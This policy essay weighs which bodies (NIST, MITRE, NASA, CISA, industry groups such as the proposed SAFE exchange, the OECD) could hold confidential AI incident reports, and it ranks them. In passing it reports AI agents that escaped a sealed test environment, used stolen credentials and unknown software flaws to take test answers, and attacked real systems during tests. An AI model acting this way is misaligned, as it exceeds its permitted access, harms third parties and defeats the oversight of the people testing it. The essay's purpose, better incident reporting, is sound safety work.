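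A federal statistics agency would have stronger legal protection, because the law behind SafeOCS, the offshore oil and gas programme, would cover it too. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which collects data on companies' research spending, could be a suitable host because it belongs to the National Science Foundation, which does not regulate AI. But the law would allow it to use the reports only for statistical purposes, so it couldn't warn a company's rivals about a particular fault. It could also publish very little without revealing which company it was describing, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

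### MITRE and the AI Incident Database

MITRE, the non-profit that pools airline data for the FAA, has run an AI incident-sharing scheme since October 2024. Companies submit accounts of attacks on their AI systems, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing them with other participants. It has the expertise and is used to holding information that competitors wouldn't give one another directly.

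Its protection for reports is mostly contractual, though, so a court could probably order it to hand one over. It also depends on federal sponsors. In April 2025, its contract to run the main international catalogue of software vulnerabilities came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it, even though the catalogue was far better known than any AI reporting scheme would be at the start.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit behind the AI Incident Database, is more independent of government and the large developers. It can publish freely and has years of experience classifying incidents. But its work has been with public information, and to receive confidential reports it would need secure systems, staff who could interview engineers, and several years of guaranteed funding. No statute specifically protects what it would hold, and as a small charity it would struggle to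 fight a subpoena from a company with hundreds of lawyers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the forum's slides from NIST's workshop, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions, aimed at learning and prevention, and incident reporting as formal notice to a government body.

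According to the forum's issue brief on the same subject, a developer may also voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or on early results from its own tests, on mutually agreed terms (Frontier Model Forum (2026)). NASA's aviation system doesn't fit either of the forum's two categories well. It exists for learning, like information sharing, but it takes formal reports from individuals, whose employers may never know they reported. The two categories barely cover an engineer who wants to report something the company would rather keep private.

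As a custodian, the forum would have excellent expertise and quick access to people who could fix a problem. It would be weakest on publication, because the companies described in the reports would also govern the body deciding what to release. Engineers would have to report their employer's mistakes to a group that the employer helps run.

### What SAFE would require

The most detailed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chipmaker Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members drafted it, and the alliance published it as a request for comments on 4 August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

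The alliance formed just after the intrusion at Hugging Face became public. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had therefore recently been a victim when it helped draft the reporting rules. On 31 July Anthropic described three models that had attacked targets during tests because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that one attack reached a real cybersecurity company.

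Under the draft, members would report when an AI system gets into somebody else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. A company would still have to report an event if the model had treated the real system as a simulation. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the text quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

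Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where security, the law and any investigation allow |
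| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

These requirements are demanding for a voluntary scheme, but they would not have made much difference in July. If OpenAI had belonged to SAFE and had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion on 16 July, when Hugging Face reportedly contained it, its confidential report would have been due on 22 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day earlier. The requirement to notify victims immediately might have mattered more.

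Members would also have to preserve evidence. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, records of the agent's actions, configurations, software versions, credentials, approvals and a full timeline. Reviewers would ask, among other things, whether a cloud or testing supplier had undermined a safeguard that everyone assumed was working. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. If an agent had reached real systems by accident, these might include blocking outgoing network connections by default and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear.

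### How far SAFE resembles NASA's system

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told Axios that the exchange was modelled on NASA's system. Boitano compared the software that surrounds an AI agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. But it is the NTSB that uses flight recorders, to investigate accidents, whereas NASA's analysts work mainly from what people tell them.

SAFE's evidence would be better than NASA's for establishing what an agent did, but much harder to de-identify. A file of credentials, configurations and timestamps identifies the company at once and may identify the engineer who approved the test. Investigators also often can't tell from logs why a tired team skipped a check, which is the kind of thing NASA telephones people to find out.

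Under the proposal, SAFE itself would collect and analyse the reports. The Linux Foundation recommends independent governance so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings, but it doesn't name an outside body to keep the files. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* lists an independent data holder and a settled governance structure among the things SAFE lacks. If staff on loan from member companies did the analysis, they would be reading their competitors' incident logs.

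SAFE also has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect a company that volunteers damaging details. The alliance expects the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing intelligence to be enough. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia founded the coalition, and the most important companies hadn't joined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all absent in August, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside in September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the leading developers could talk to one another there, but many of the companies exposed to their agents' mistakes were in a different organisation.

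The alliance responded to worries about Nvidia's control by moving on 2 September to the Linux Foundation, which hosts software projects that competing companies develop together. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed such a group, and thought the move should make others more willing to contribute. The move does reduce Nvidia's control. But the foundation is neutral between vendors rather than independent of them, since it is a trade association that companies pay to join and was one of the alliance's first partners.

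### The missing public custodian

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who misheard a clearance, thinks the comparison with aviation shows what SAFE leaves out. NASA is a public agency that doesn't regulate aviation and has nothing to sell. SAFE would admit governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers", and he found no international public institution in the draft.

Accascina argues, in part, that whoever runs the exchange will decide what counts as an incident and which evidence matters, and that those decisions will be hard to reverse once companies have built their systems around them. In CircleID, Accascina compares this with the coordination of internet names and addresses, which the United States handed to a private body after 1998. Arguments over that body's legitimacy continued until the American government gave up its special role in 2016.

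Accascina proposes a fairly modest remedy. Public institutions would help design the categories, data formats and tests, and distribute de-identified lessons, but they would have no veto and no access to confidential reports. This would make SAFE more legitimate, especially in countries with no large AI company. The industry's exchange would still hold the files, so there would be no public custodian.

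Nobody from the alliance replied in the comments beneath the article. Justin Philip Flores, a reader, asked what SAFE could offer, since pilots report partly to gain immunity and lawmakers would be reluctant to grant it to AI companies. Accascina answered that it would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all." That is true, but its usefulness would depend on which incidents companies chose to report.

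In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. There has been no sign since then that SAFE has begun accepting reports.

The OECD is the most obvious international candidate to do what SAFE doesn't. It runs the AI Incidents Monitor and has published work towards a common reporting framework. It can't fine a developer, and intergovernmental bodies usually have legal immunities that would make it hard for a national court to obtain their files. But its members are governments, including some that regulate AI, and an engineer in California might doubt that it could keep a name from them. It also has no direct way to get a fault fixed. It seems better suited to setting common definitions and circulating lessons than to taking confidential reports from engineers.

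### A regulator in the same department

NIST's main weakness as a custodian may soon be that it is part of the Commerce Department. Three proposals before Congress would each create an AI regulator in that department, with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The proposals, none of which is law, are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to the SAFE exchange.

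The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most relevant reporting provisions. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to this official. The bill's definition of such an incident is wider than California's because it includes stolen model weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody has been hurt.

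The bill would also let any member of the public report confidentially, which would include an engineer. But the protection is thin:

- The Under Secretary must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The reporting provisions do not promise that the department won't use a report against the person or company that sent it.
- State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and those who did could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. As written, this covers reports from the public as well as from companies, though later regulations might narrow it.
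- The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public. An engineer could take the risk of reporting and never get a reader.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the same official would make rules for developers and license their auditors. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The regulator would therefore receive the reports, much as the FAA did in 1975, but with less immunity. This is a sensible design for compulsory reports of serious incidents, but it doesn't meet the need for a confidential channel.

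The office itself is also not firmly established. The July text creates the post within a list of definitions, and an essay on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. A narrower bill from June, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would also send reports to Commerce. It would require developers to tell the Secretary about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

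The other two December proposals would change the problems a custodian faced. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so an honest near-miss report could delay a product. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. Evaluators might see some incidents themselves, which would give the government something like the FAA's radar. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would make company lawyers even more nervous about written accounts.

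The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fill the gap. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. Those dated commitments don't include a channel for incident reports.

If NIST held confidential reports while a regulator worked elsewhere in the Commerce Department, both would answer to the same Secretary, who could influence their budgets and choose or recommend their leaders. The department already has an enforcement arm that matters to AI companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips.

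The Census Bureau, which is also part of the Commerce Department, shows that an agency can keep records confidential from the rest of the department. Federal law forbids even the Secretary to use the bureau's individual records for anything but statistics, and employees who disclose them can go to prison. But Congress suspended this protection during the Second World War, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans living in Washington, as the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer established in 2007.

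An agreement between two Commerce offices would be much weaker than the census law, because the Secretary could tell them to change it. NIST would need a statute that barred the Secretary and the new regulator from seeking reporters' names, made disclosure a crime and gave the reporting service its own budget line. With those provisions, separation within the department would probably satisfy companies, whose lawyers can read the statute. It might not satisfy an engineer who knows only that both offices belong to Commerce. The FAA's internal separation for its air traffic controllers depends partly on their union, and few AI engineers have one.

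### A ranking, and what would change it

The table shows how the candidates stand now, before any new law.

| Candidate | No power to punish | Legal protection | Secure money | AI expertise | Route to a fix | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Passes | Needs a statute | Yearly appropriation | Strong | Can write lessons into standards | Strong |
| CAISI | Passes, but the June draft would change that | Needs a statute | Yearly appropriation | Strong | Works directly with developers | May need developers' goodwill |
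| CISA | Partial: has subpoena power | Strong, for cyber incidents | Yearly appropriation | Strong on security | Strong on security | Good once a flaw is fixed |
| NASA | Passes | Needs a statute | Needs its own budget line | Would have to hire | Can only warn | Strong |
| Statistics agency | Passes | Strong | Yearly appropriation | Would have to hire | Weak | Statistics only |
| MITRE | Passes | Mostly contracts | Depends on federal sponsors | Strong | Good among participants | Limited by its agreements |
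| AI Incident Database | Passes | None specific | Grants | Good, on a small scale | Weak | Strong |
| Frontier Model Forum | Passes, but employers govern it | Mostly contracts | Members can leave | Strong | Strong among members | Weak |
| SAFE | Passes, but companies dominate it | None | Not settled | Strong on security | Strong among members | Promised, with exceptions |
| OECD | Passes | Probably strong | Member governments | Moderate | Weak | Good |

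Ranking the bodies requires assumptions about the law and about who will report. The first column below assumes that Congress creates a regulator in the Commerce Department, that companies send most of the reports, and that the chosen body gets a protective statute and five years of funding from a source other than the regulator. Each of the other columns changes one of these assumptions. The rankings are based on judgement, and bodies ranked next to each other differ only slightly.

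| Rank | Commerce regulator, companies report | No federal regulator, companies report | Commerce regulator, employees report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MITRE | NIST | NASA |
| 2 | NASA | MITRE | MITRE |
| 3 | CISA | CISA | AI Incident Database's non-profit |
| 4 | NIST, behind a statutory wall | Frontier Model Forum or SAFE | Statistics agency |
| 5 | Frontier Model Forum or SAFE | NASA | NIST, behind a statutory wall |

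MITRE ranks first for companies because it understands AI incidents, already handles competing companies' secrets and is outside the Commerce Department. The assumed statute and funding would fix its two worst failings. NASA is a close second and would overtake MITRE if it could recruit good engineers quickly. CISA would rank higher if all AI incidents were security incidents.

Without a federal regulator, the main objection to NIST disappears. NIST could turn a lesson from one company's near miss into guidance for all of them, which would be harder for MITRE. NASA becomes a weaker choice because its distance from a regulator matters less, although state attorneys general and private lawsuits would remain a concern. The United States is close to this position now, so the case for NIST is reasonable today. But a custodian takes years to earn trust, and Congress could undermine NIST's neutrality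 within months of the reporting system opening.

If employees are the reporters, experience of protecting individuals matters more than knowledge of AI, and NASA has the most such experience. Industry bodies drop out of the top five because the reporter's employer may help to run them, and CISA drops out because of the other work of its parent department, Homeland Security. The non-profit rises in the ranking only because the assumed statute would let it resist a subpoena.

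The assumption of a statute matters most because, under existing American law, only CISA and the statistics agencies could offer reporters much protection. CISA's protection covers only cyber incidents, and the statistics agencies could do little with a single urgent report.

Congress could also divide the work between two organisations, so that neither would need the other's expertise. NASA could interview the engineer who reports an incident, remove the names and pass the technical account to specialists at MITRE or NIST. Airlines already give MITRE reports without employees' names. The specialists might still guess the company from the technical details, and NASA would have to relay their questions to the engineer before destroying the record of the engineer's name.
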